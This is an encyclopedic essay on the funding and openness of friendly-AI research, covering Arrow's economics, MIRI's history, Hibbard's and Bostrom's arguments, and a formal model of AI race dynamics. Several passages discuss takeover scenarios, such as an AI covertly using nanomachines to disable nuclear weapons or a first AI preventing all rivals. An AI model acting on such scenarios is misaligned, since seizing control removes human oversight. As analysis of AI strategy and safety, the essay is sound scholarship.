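# Public Funding and Shared Results in Friendly AI Projects

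## What is paid for and what can be shared

Friendly AI is the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced artificial intelligence designed to keep goals that benefit humans, even as it improves itself. Nobody has built such a system. The people who want to build one have disagreed for more than twenty years about who should pay for the work and how much of it to share. Some have wanted governments or donors to fund it and the public to own the results. Others have feared that publishing the results would help a less careful team finish first.

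Most of these plans aim at artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The worry about such a system goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good proposed that machines able to make themselves smarter would keep finding improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the Singularity Institute, uses Good's term for this, the "intelligence explosion", and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk that it ends in catastrophe. Such a machine could do great harm without any hostility, by pursuing a goal that takes no account of people.

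Friendliness adds work to a project that is already hard. According to a textbook summary quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Yudkowsky holds that designers should build it in from the start. An entry of the same name on the discussion site LessWrong defines the field's open problems as those that a team must solve to build a friendly AI but could plausibly skip when building a superintelligence with arbitrary values. One candidate is how to state human values precisely enough for a machine to follow them. A team that skips such problems saves money and may still have a powerful machine to sell, while a team that works on them may have nothing to sell for years, and the main benefit of its success would be preventing a disaster.

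Companies have some reason to pay for safety, since customers avoid products that misbehave and courts can award damages. That reason weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can lose no more than it owns and other people bear the rest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors that the cost of a catastrophic AI incident could exceed its available insurance, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss* (2026).

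### Why markets underpay for knowledge

Economists call knowledge a non-rival good because one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, which is not true of bread or computer time. If a laboratory finds a better way to train a model, a thousand others can adopt it without the first laboratory losing it.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed why this property makes it hard to earn a living by selling knowledge. Once a discovery exists, the best price for society is the cost of passing it on, which is often close to nothing. At that price the discoverer never recovers the cost of the search. If she charges more, some people who could have used the discovery go without. She may not be able to charge at all, because her first customer can copy the discovery and pass it on, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them.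 Patents only partly solve this problem. Information is also hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge its worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay.

Risk makes matters worse because nobody can predict the result of research from the money spent on it, and insurance against failure would weaken the researcher's incentive to succeed. A large corporation can run many small projects and offset the failures with the successes, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

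In Arrow's model of a cost-cutting invention, the shortfall grows with the size of the discovery. Suppose buyers take 100 units of a good, minus one for every dollar of its price. Competing firms make and sell it for $60, so they sell 40 units. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge the firms a royalty of $10 a unit. The price stays at $60, and she collects $400, the whole gain from her work. If she cuts the cost to $10 instead, her most profitable royalty is $45. The price falls to $55, sales rise to 45 units, and she collects $2,025, while buyers gain another $212.50 that she cannot charge for. If the method were free to all, the price would fall to $10 and the total gain would be $3,250. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions. He expected the underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose only use is as an input to more research.

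This problem is acute in AGI safety research. If the research prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including competitors and people who contributed nothing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore treats safety as a public good, meaning one that benefits all and that nobody can easily withhold from those who do not pay. This is the usual argument for funding such research with public or philanthropic money.

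Investors plainly do fund AI in 2026, and the argument does not imply otherwise. They pay for research when a company can keep the results to itself long enough to profit from them, so private money tends to come with a reason for secrecy. Some private incentives remain even when research is open. Bostrom points out that a firm that publishes an idea still has a head start in using it, may sell something that the idea makes more valuable, and can recruit better researchers, who like to publish. He also cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, a philanthropist who gives inventions away discourages so much private research that growth falls. The case for outside money is therefore strongest where no company could profit from the results, as with basic theory and much of safety research.

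### Four forms of funding

Arrow concluded that government, or some other body that does not answer to profit and loss, would have to finance part of research. Public funding here means money or computing time from governments, and philanthropic funding means gifts from foundations and individuals. The money reaches AI projects in four main forms:

- Gifts to one organisation, where donors choose a team they trust and let it decide how to spend the money.
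- Grants to many teams, where a funder invites proposals and spreads its money over several approaches.
- Public computing time, where a government lets researchers run their work on a supercomputer it has paid for.
- A laboratory owned by governments, which pay for its staff and machines together, as European states do at CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva.

Arrow thought it important to begin a line of research with a wide variety of studies, because nobody knows early on which approach will work, and to drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in. That favours grants to many teams. He also doubted that research had to be organised around firms, and suggested that individuals could do far more of it if someone rented them the equipment, which is close to what public computing time provides.

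In all four forms, the funder mostly pays for effort before seeing results. Arrow studied the same problem in military contracts, where the government covered a contractor's costs and added a fixed fee. He conceded that this invited abuse, but payment by results would have exposed inventors to risks that few could bear, and contractors who hoped for another contract still had a reason to do well.

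Arrow's colleague C. J. Hitch was less comfortable, and in a comment printed with Arrow's essay he recalled that before the Second World War American aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Army Air Corps bought the one that flew best. By the 1960s a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, so the Air Force picked a winner from drawings. Companies promised too much at that stage, and the winner then had no competitor. A government that puts all its AI money into a single laboratory runs a similar risk, though it may have little choice if even one serious attempt costs more than it can easily afford.

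### What the frontier costs in 2026

Work at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers who build them, has become extremely expensive. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cites people familiar with the company's finances. Cash burn is what a company spends beyond what it takes in. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, puts OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue at about $35 billion, so it will probably spend close to $80 billion that year.

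According to the data firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. At that rate, a $10 million grant would have covered a little over two hours.

Not all of that computing goes into research, because Anthropic also uses the same chips to answer customers' requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives an estimate of at least $5.93 billion, out of a bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. The smaller figure is the better comparison for a public or donor-funded project that hopes to build frontier systems itself. A project that studies safety on smaller models, or works out theory on paper, can do useful work with a tiny fraction of that money.

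### What a project can share

Openness means sharing part of a project with outsiders, and the parts differ a good deal. Bostrom distinguishes between code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

| Part of the project | Example of sharing it |
|---|---|
| Code | Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu released the source code of machine-learning platforms under open-source licences. |
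| Science | Researchers at the same four companies presented their methods at conferences and posted papers online. |
| Data | A developer publishes the text from which its model learned, so that outsiders can search it for errors. |
| Safety methods | A laboratory describes a technique for keeping a system under control, or a test that reveals dangerous behaviour. |
| Capabilities | A company reports what its best system can do now and what it expects the next one to do. |
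| Goals | A developer publishes its purpose and the rules for who can overrule its managers. |

The weights of today's models fit none of these rows well. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training produces, and together they determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and records of how its makers trained it. With the weights alone, other researchers can use and modify a model, but they cannot retrace how it was made.

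Each part can also be more or less open. Bostrom observes that even the most open laboratories of his day were far from fully open, since none had put cameras and microphones in its offices to let outsiders follow research meetings. He describes openness as a vector, a set of separate quantities, although people tend to speak of it as all or nothing.

Anthropic discloses a good deal about its goals and governance but keeps the weights of its Claude models to itself. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before offering shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also explains that a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board, and that the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.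 However, Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split of its computing between research and customers. Another developer might put its weights online without disclosing what it plans to build next.

Publishing goals is also easier than enforcing them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Outsiders can at least debate this because the company published the rules.

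### The difficulty with sharing

When a project shares its work, outsiders find mistakes that its own team misses. Bostrom suspects that this outside scrutiny matters most for safety, because a team gets plenty of objective feedback on whether its system is clever and much less on whether it is safe. Sharing also earns trust, and rivals and governments that expect to benefit from a project's success have less reason to race against it.

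Sharing its results can also erase a leading project's lead. In Bostrom's example, a team has a fully working system but needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it. With a two-year lead, it can take that time. If it has published its algorithms and code, several competitors may be only weeks behind, and only one needs to go ahead without the controls to overtake the team. The team must then choose between completing its safety work and finishing first. This pressure to cut safety work in order to win is called a race dynamic, and a project can face it whoever funds it. In thezvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry.

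Whether sharing helps on balance depends partly on what a project shares, and Bostrom reaches different verdicts on different kinds of openness. One compromise is selective sharing, which means publishing safety methods and goals while withholding whatever would mainly help others build more powerful systems. Another is tiered access, which gives vetted outsiders, such as safety researchers or government inspectors, more than the public gets. Both require someone to decide what to withhold. This is hardest near the end of a project, when the method for controlling a system may depend on the details of how that system works. An outsider could not check such a method without learning much of what a rival would want to know.

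## The Singularity Institute: from an open-source plan to private research

The first organisation devoted to friendly AI grew out of a plan to make AI code freely available. Yudkowsky, then twenty, announced the plan on 1 January 2000 on mailing lists for enthusiasts of future technology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained how he meant to create an intelligence greater than any human's, an event he called the Singularity. He planned to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using each improvement to make the next. In the announcement he gave 2010 as the target date. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to produce weapons that could destroy humanity around then.

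### Open code on a deadline

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project to write on a realistic budget. He therefore wanted volunteers to help build the core of the system, which he called Aicore, as open-source software. Anyone could read the code, use it for free and send in improvements. Companies would build products on it, as they had built on the open standards of the World Wide Web. He expected the first products to be tools that help programmers find bugs. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would employ a few full-time developers and later fund the team that built the seed AI.

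Most of his reasons for open source concerned labour. He argued that a closed project has to spend money on every brilliant idea, because paid staff must write and test it, whereas in an open project the same idea attracts more programmers, some of whom bring better designs as well as more hours. He rejected venture capital for the same reason. Investors would probably insist on owning the core of the system, leaving him with ten paid developers when he might have had one and a thousand volunteers. He also worried that a company could patent a necessary algorithm and, because American patents last twenty years, block the project until long after his deadline. He proposed a licence requiring anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use the resulting inventions.

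Foundation grants and wealthy donors would fund the institute, with Silicon Valley millionaires as the main source in the long run. Yudkowsky guessed that $100,000 to $1 million would support one or two projects and that about $10 million would pay for full development teams. He thought the institute should definitely be able to finish the job with $100 million to $1 billion.

Openness would also protect the engineers from their own board. Yudkowsky feared that wealthy backers on the board would lose their nerve when the seed AI was ready, or demand last-minute rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. If the code was public and the staff were free to leave, the engineers could take their work to a new institute. He wanted the Singularity Institute to publish its accounts and even its salaries, partly to make such a move practical and partly to earn donors' trust.

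The public would have had no such protection. Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to decide how to program the final system, and he rejected a vote on the question, even a worldwide one. Once the program looked promising enough, the staff would quietly rent a supercomputer and run it. In Bostrom's terms, he offered open code and open accounts but kept the decision to launch private. He also didn't worry much about what others might do with his published ideas for an AI. He wrote that anyone bright enough to use them without his help could also find their own way.

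Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the first money. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky declared large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000. In a note at the top of the document, he explained that the institute did not currently plan to use open-source development and that a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He wrote that he now understood seed AI better and that it might need fewer resources than he had thought. If it proved harder than expected, the old plan would still be a valid fallback.

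Yudkowsky had chosen open source because he needed labour he could not afford. His stated reason for dropping it was that he thought he needed less labour, not that it was dangerous. The safety case for secrecy probably came later. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. Seed AI proved harder than expected, but by then he had a different reason to keep a working design private, and he never returned to open source as a fallback.

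### Flare, OpenCog and the donors

The institute gave up open source gradually. On 23 July 2001 it launched Flare, an open-source programming language, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. Flare would hold both programs and data in XML, an easily extended text format, so that a program could attach notes to any of its own parts. Yudkowsky had argued in the plan that a self-improving AI would eventually need such a language. He also liked Flare as a first project because ordinary programmers could understand it and soon do something with it, whereas an AI would take years of work before it did anything interesting.

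Yudkowsky had hoped for a public version within a year and a lasting community of volunteers within three. The institute quietly shelved the work in less than a year and officially cancelled it in 2003, so his theory about volunteer labour was never properly tested. His own research was also moving toward theory that nobody had worked out, and even a thousand spare-time programmers, though very useful for debugging, could not help much with that. On his website he later described his aim as a formal theory of how a mind would modify itself, and called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

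The institute returned to open source after Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, became its director of research in 2007. In July 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, backed the launch of OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed at AGI, although the institute had decided against open source for its own seed AI. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, supported eleven interns that summer. Yudkowsky had wanted this kind of help in 2000, from outsiders whose wages the institute did not have to pay. The institute sponsored OpenCog for about two years, and the project remained the centre of Goertzel's work there until 2010.

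Private donors paid for nearly all of this. *SIAI*, a LessWrong user's 2011 examination of the tax filings, is the best account of the early finances. According to *SIAI*, the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and by salary from 2006, when donations rose sharply. Three men gave a total of $323,000 in 2007. The table combines their gifts with the main fundraising drives and foundation grants listed in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

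| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Peter Thiel, matching other people's gifts | up to $100,000 |
| 2007 | Peter Thiel | $125,000 |
| 2007 | Robert F. Zahra Jr | $123,000 |
| 2007 | Brian Cartmell | $75,000 |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, matching other people's gifts | up to $125,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
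| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million over two years |

Cryptocurrency holders, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, also gave heavily in 2017 and 2021. The institute's one commercial success was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it began in 2006. It started charging for admission in 2008 and made a surplus in 2010. In its 2011 plan, the institute called the summit a growing source of funding, but it sold the event the following year.

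These sums were small for the task. The 2007 gifts brought the institute to the funding level at which Yudkowsky had expected to run one or two projects, and its reserves would not have lasted a year without new donations. In 2009 a former contractor stole $118,803 from the institute. Even the 2020 grant was less than the $10 million he had thought necessary for full development teams.

The institute made its research private even though it lacked the usual commercial motive for secrecy, since its donors did not want a product to sell. Philanthropic funding allows a nonprofit to publish its results, but if it fears what others would do with them, it has as much reason to withhold them as a company protecting its profits.

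### Hibbard's case for an open design

While the institute was sponsoring OpenCog, one of its critics, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought openness should be required of everyone. He had been releasing open-source software for displaying scientific data since 1989. In *Open Source AI* (2008), he worried as much about a small group using AI to rule everyone else as about an AI turning against humanity.

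Hibbard began with the problem that people who act for others, such as officials for voters or managers for shareholders, may serve themselves instead. The usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard argued that the designers of a superhuman AI represent all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and that the temptation to abuse that position would be intense. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as humanity's agents and to require an open design.

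Hibbard's comparison makes a strong case that someone outside the project must be able to examine an AI design, but a weaker case for making the design public. Shareholders can dismiss a manager they catch being dishonest, but nobody can yet dismiss an AI designer on humanity's behalf. Without that power, disclosure might only tell people what was about to happen to them. Shareholders also don't need every document published, because they send in auditors who read the books in confidence. Independent inspectors could read an AI design on the same terms.

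Hibbard's next argument, about mistakes, concerned Yudkowsky's hope of proving mathematically that an AI would stay friendly however often it rewrote itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody could prove what an AI would achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would remain friendly. Hibbard thought this reply failed. He argued that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and that a proof about its intentions therefore requires a proof about the world as well.

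That claim seems too strong. Assuming the computer works as specified, a programmer can prove that a chess program will never change its rule for scoring positions, without proving that it will ever win a game. However, a friendly AI would have to run for a very long time on real hardware, which might not always work as specified. Hibbard concluded that if no guarantee was possible, as many intelligent people as possible should search the design for flaws. He added that even if a proof was possible, mathematicians would be best able to find errors in it if it was public.

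Experience in cryptography supports him on this. In a LessWrong discussion of the institute's plans, one participant pointed out that cryptographers had spent decades learning to prove their schemes secure and still made mistakes, either in the proofs or by defining "secure" in a way that didn't capture what people needed. He expected proofs of friendliness to be worse on both counts. Another participant doubted the comparison, since proofs that ordinary algorithms are correct seem to fail less often. The first replied that ordinary algorithms are easier to test and that "correct" is easier to define for them. Friendliness has no precise definition and can't be safely tested by trial and error.

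Hibbard also expected an open design to help politically, by reassuring people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. He found the institute's position puzzling because Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics and public opinion, yet also held that every AI must satisfy strict constraints if humanity was to avoid disaster. Hibbard asked who would enforce those constraints if governments did not, and whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that took control of the world before governments could react. The question was fair, since in 2000 Yudkowsky had described almost exactly that, with microscopic machines multiplying in secret until they could disable the world's nuclear weapons.

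Hibbard's evidence for the political benefit was weaker. The users of his software had been generous and had never quarrelled seriously, unlike the users of a proprietary system in his department. He admitted that this was anecdotal. It also came from three-dimensional data visualization, where the stakes were low because the software could not be used to seize power.

Hibbard then addressed the danger that malicious or incompetent people would use an open design to build harmful AIs. He answered that well-meaning and competent people would have to outcompete them, and that friendly AIs could then take over the job of stopping unfriendly ones. He thought this likely because liberal democracies led in science and democratic governments controlled far more technological resources than any other institution. In 2026, however, private companies are developing the most advanced AI, and governments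 could outspend them but have not chosen to. Hibbard's answer also requires the careful teams to stay ahead after publishing their best work.

Some of Hibbard's readers feared a sudden takeoff, in which an AI passes human level and improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. Hibbard expected gradual progress up to human level, with talking computers and household robots giving the public plenty of warning. He thought any intelligence explosion could then be years or even decades away, because a brain needs time to learn from the world. The first part of this forecast has held up well, at least for talking computers, which hundreds of millions of people have now used. The second part is doubtful, because the owner of a trained AI can copy it in hours and, unlike a child, each copy starts with everything the original has learned.

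He accepted that secrecy had arguably helped humanity in the case of nuclear and biological weapons, but he thought AI was different. He argued that the people who control such weapons lose wealth and legitimacy if they use them, whereas a selfish elite would only grow stronger by using a superintelligent AI, and could even use it to prevent anyone else from building one.

This is a serious objection to secrecy, but it also counts against sharing. If the first AI can stop all later ones, whoever launches first decides the outcome, and an open design increases the number of people who might launch first. The choice between secrecy and sharing depends on whether one is more afraid of a selfish winner or a careless one. Hibbard mostly feared a selfish winner, and was still defending open-source AI in 2016, in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander.

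### The argument over secrecy

Between 2010 and 2013, the institute's supporters and critics also debated open source on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. One opponent of open source argued that publishing code lets people run the program as well as check it for errors. When a single team has an AGI almost ready, that team decides whether it has taken enough precautions. If it shares the code, each recipient decides separately, and the hastiest one determines the outcome for everyone.

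For example, if ten teams hold the code and each independently has a one-in-twenty chance of launching too soon, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. The same commenter would have preferred to let trustworthy people study the code under supervision without taking copies. He thought even this was risky, because a team that reveals it has an AGI becomes a target for spies.

A defender of openness replied that shared code acts as an equaliser. The outcome to avoid, in his view, was a disreputable organisation with a large and lasting advantage, and secrecy made that more likely. His opponent answered that sharing would prevent this only under four conditions, and put a rough probability on each:

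- No AI ever improves itself suddenly (0.4).
- Nobody adds secret improvements to the shared code and gains an advantage that way (0.2).
- Competing AIs keep one another in balance at every stage (0.05).
- No developer can make a system more powerful by making its goals less stable (0.5).

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.2 per cent. The figures were guesses, and the test was harsh, because openness could reduce the danger of a single corrupt winner without removing it, and the defender already expected some organisations to keep their code secret. Still, the second condition points to a real weakness in his case, since a secretive team can read everything an open team publishes and share nothing in return.

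The defender also replied that users of open software can leave a bad owner, as the developers of the office suite LibreOffice had just done when they lost confidence in Oracle and continued the project on their own. His opponent pointed out that having a good program does not stop somebody else from running a bad one. The defender also argued that sharing is an honest signal because it requires sacrifice. Well-meaning teams could recognise one another by it and combine their efforts, while secretive teams would get no help. This might work in a field where many teams make steady contributions, but it would help little if a single selfish team needed only the last piece.

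The critics were more persuasive about how secrecy harmed the institute itself. Public discussion of decision theory on LessWrong had brought in people who later became its research associates, and one participant asked why the institute did not discuss its strategy publicly too. Others thought the subject too important for a small group to handle alone and urged the institute to work with existing universities. Some did not trust the institute. One of them held it to roughly the standard it wanted to apply to machines, writing that people who planned to shape the universe should either prove that they were friendly or make all their work transparent.

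Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, accepted part of this. He promised to publish the strategic plan, tax filings and monthly progress reports, and said he was starting from "pretty close to 0 on transparency". That was far from the published accounts and salaries in the 2000 plan. He refused to publish board minutes because the institute would then have to spend a great deal of time explaining each decision or face criticism for decisions that looked arbitrary. He also expected to gain more from an hour each with two well-informed researchers, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom, than from four hours writing up his thoughts for strangers.

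The most influential criticism came from a possible funder, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In May 2012 he published a long assessment on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which questioned both the institute's record as an organisation and its reasoning about AI. One dispute concerned "tool" AI, software that gives people information and leaves them to act on it. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Karnofsky also doubted that the institute could produce measurable results.

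Muehlhauser read a draft and largely agreed, telling Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute had never answered in clear writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that after his appointment he phoned the institute's official advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. A badly managed company eventually loses customers, but donors to a research group with no product can judge it only by its publications and reputation, so each result it withholds makes problems harder for them to notice.

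In early 2013 the institute said, in answer to questions on LessWrong, that it would decide case by case what to publish. It would discuss low-risk questions in public, and Yudkowsky was then writing a series on open problems in friendly AI. For more sensitive work, he and a few others would meet and decide, as they were about to do with one result. The institute did not expect to be ahead of other AGI projects, and it hoped to share safety ideas with them while taking care over anything dangerous. Unlike a leading company, it had no lead to protect, so its remaining reason for secrecy was the fear of helping a less careful team build a powerful system.

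The institute's long-term ambition had not changed. In October 2013 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he described the strategy as bringing together people who could map the theoretical problems and finding enough money to pay them.

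### Closed by default

The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a good deal of theory over the next few years, including a widely noticed 2016 paper on reasoning under uncertainty. In 2018 it announced that it would keep much of its research private by default. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the reason was the risk that sensitive safety work would be misused if it spread. Such work can be sensitive because a theory of how a mind can reason reliably about itself might also help somebody build a more capable mind.

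Under the 2013 rule, the staff discussed whether a result was too dangerous to publish. After 2018, they needed a reason to publish any result, so one that was harmless but dull could easily go unpublished. This strengthened the earlier objections that outside researchers could not correct or build on work they had not seen, and that possible recruits had less to judge the institute by. MIRI still published some work. In 2018 it released *Embedded Agency*, a series on how to think about an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and in 2021 its researcher Scott Garrabrant presented a new approach to cause and effect.

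MIRI kept its main funder despite its secrecy. In 2020, two years after the change of policy, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had since co-founded, awarded MIRI the largest grant it had yet received. A foundation that gives millions can ask to discuss unpublished work privately. Other researchers and the public have no such access, so for them the grant is only indirect evidence that the work was any good.

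MIRI then shifted its focus away from building a friendly AI itself. It paused its public communications in 2022 to concentrate on research, but in 2023 Yudkowsky was campaigning publicly for a halt to advanced AI development. In 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance research team, which studies how rules for AI could work in practice, and began contributing to international policy discussions. In 2000 Yudkowsky had listed "no interference from politicians" among the conditions for the easiest and safest path to the Singularity, but MIRI now works with policymakers on how to control the systems that others are building.

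## Whether a leading project should share its work

MIRI had no lead over other projects to protect, but it kept its research private because it feared what a careless team might do with it. The choice is harder for a project near the front. It became pressing in December 2015, when OpenAI's founders announced a laboratory that would make its work available to everyone. Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, knew of no academic work that directly addressed whether such openness would be good for the world. He published his own analysis as a technical report in 2016 and in a journal the following year. Unless he qualifies the term, he uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

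### The short-term case

Bostrom expected the immediate gain from further openness to be positive but small, because AI developers already published so much. Over a longer period, a law or custom that made every developer publish would reduce the profits that pay for new research. It would also save money, since inventors would no longer have to negotiate the use of overlapping patents and laboratories would stop repeating one another's work. Firms would still have some reasons to do research, such as training staff who can understand other people's discoveries. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger.

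The case for openness is stronger when a single funder chooses to share its own work. Others keep their patents and trade secrets, so companies retain most of their incentives while anyone can build on the free results. Bostrom therefore thought it plausible that a philanthropic funder would speed progress more by pursuing open science. He assumed that the income lost by not selling the results would otherwise have gone to consumption that didn't help research. He limited the claim to theory and better working methods, excluding products that compete directly with commercial ones.

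In Saint-Paul's growth model, giving away inventions can reduce the total number of inventions, because free inventions can take customers from companies that would have funded their own. If a donor gives away ten inventions a year and companies respond by abandoning fifteen, the world has five fewer inventions each year.

Bostrom also thought that faster progress would be welcome in the near term. Driverless vehicles, for example, could eventually prevent most of the 1.2 million deaths a year that he attributed to road accidents. He worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but did not think they outweighed the likely benefits. On near-term grounds alone, he favoured almost any increase in openness.

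### The long-term case

Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems in the long term. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

Openness probably brings advanced AI sooner, and whether that is desirable depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to hurry. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction than about getting advanced AI a few years earlier. Bostrom suspected that openness would speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety researchers already publish most of their work. He expected the overall effect on speed to be modest.

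The effect on competition worried him more. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. The leader may then lack the months it needs to test its controls, and may be unable to use controls that make its system perform worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a short lead would lose the race by using the safe one, but a developer with a long lead could use it while looking for a better method or negotiating an agreement with its rivals.

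Sharing makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for sharing. Bostrom agreed, but argued that when everyone has the algorithms, computers become the scarce resource and power goes to whoever has them. Existing governments and wealthy companies would then keep much of their influence. Some people would prefer that to being ruled by whichever small group made the crucial discovery.

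If ideas are scarcer than computers, openness can instead help a small group win. Bostrom illustrated this with a hypothetical project that needs three separate ideas. A large group has a 90 per cent chance of finding each idea in time, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance. If everyone works in secret, the large group succeeds 73 per cent of the time and the lone researcher 0.1 per cent, a ratio of 729 to 1. If other people have published two of the three ideas, the ratio falls to 9 to 1. At 2026 prices, computing is a large barrier at the frontier, so published algorithms alone would mostly help organisations that are already rich.

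Bostrom also did not accept that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all build on the same published design, their systems may all contain the same flaw. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Many independent owners of advanced AI might also fail to agree on limits for weapons that are easy to make and hard to defend against. He concluded that openness about science and code would probably increase the risk of extinction. He added that openness looks better to someone who mainly wants a share of the benefits, because a small share of an enormous fortune is nearly as good as a large one.

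### A model of the race

Three years earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modeled how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on skipping precautions.

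A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, *d*:

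- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ.
- Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, since neither team gains anything from an AI that causes a disaster.
- If it wins, which happens one time in *n*, its AI is more likely to fail by *d*.

The team gains by cutting safety until the benefit, *dse*/μ, equals the cost, *d*/*n*. The equilibrium is *s* = μ/(*ne*), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent chance. If enmity, *e*, falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five choose 0.4.

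Armstrong and colleagues also solved two versions in which teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Teams | μ | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but whether public or private knowledge is safer can vary. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, disaster is less likely when all capabilities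 are public (67 per cent) than when each team knows only its own (78 per cent).

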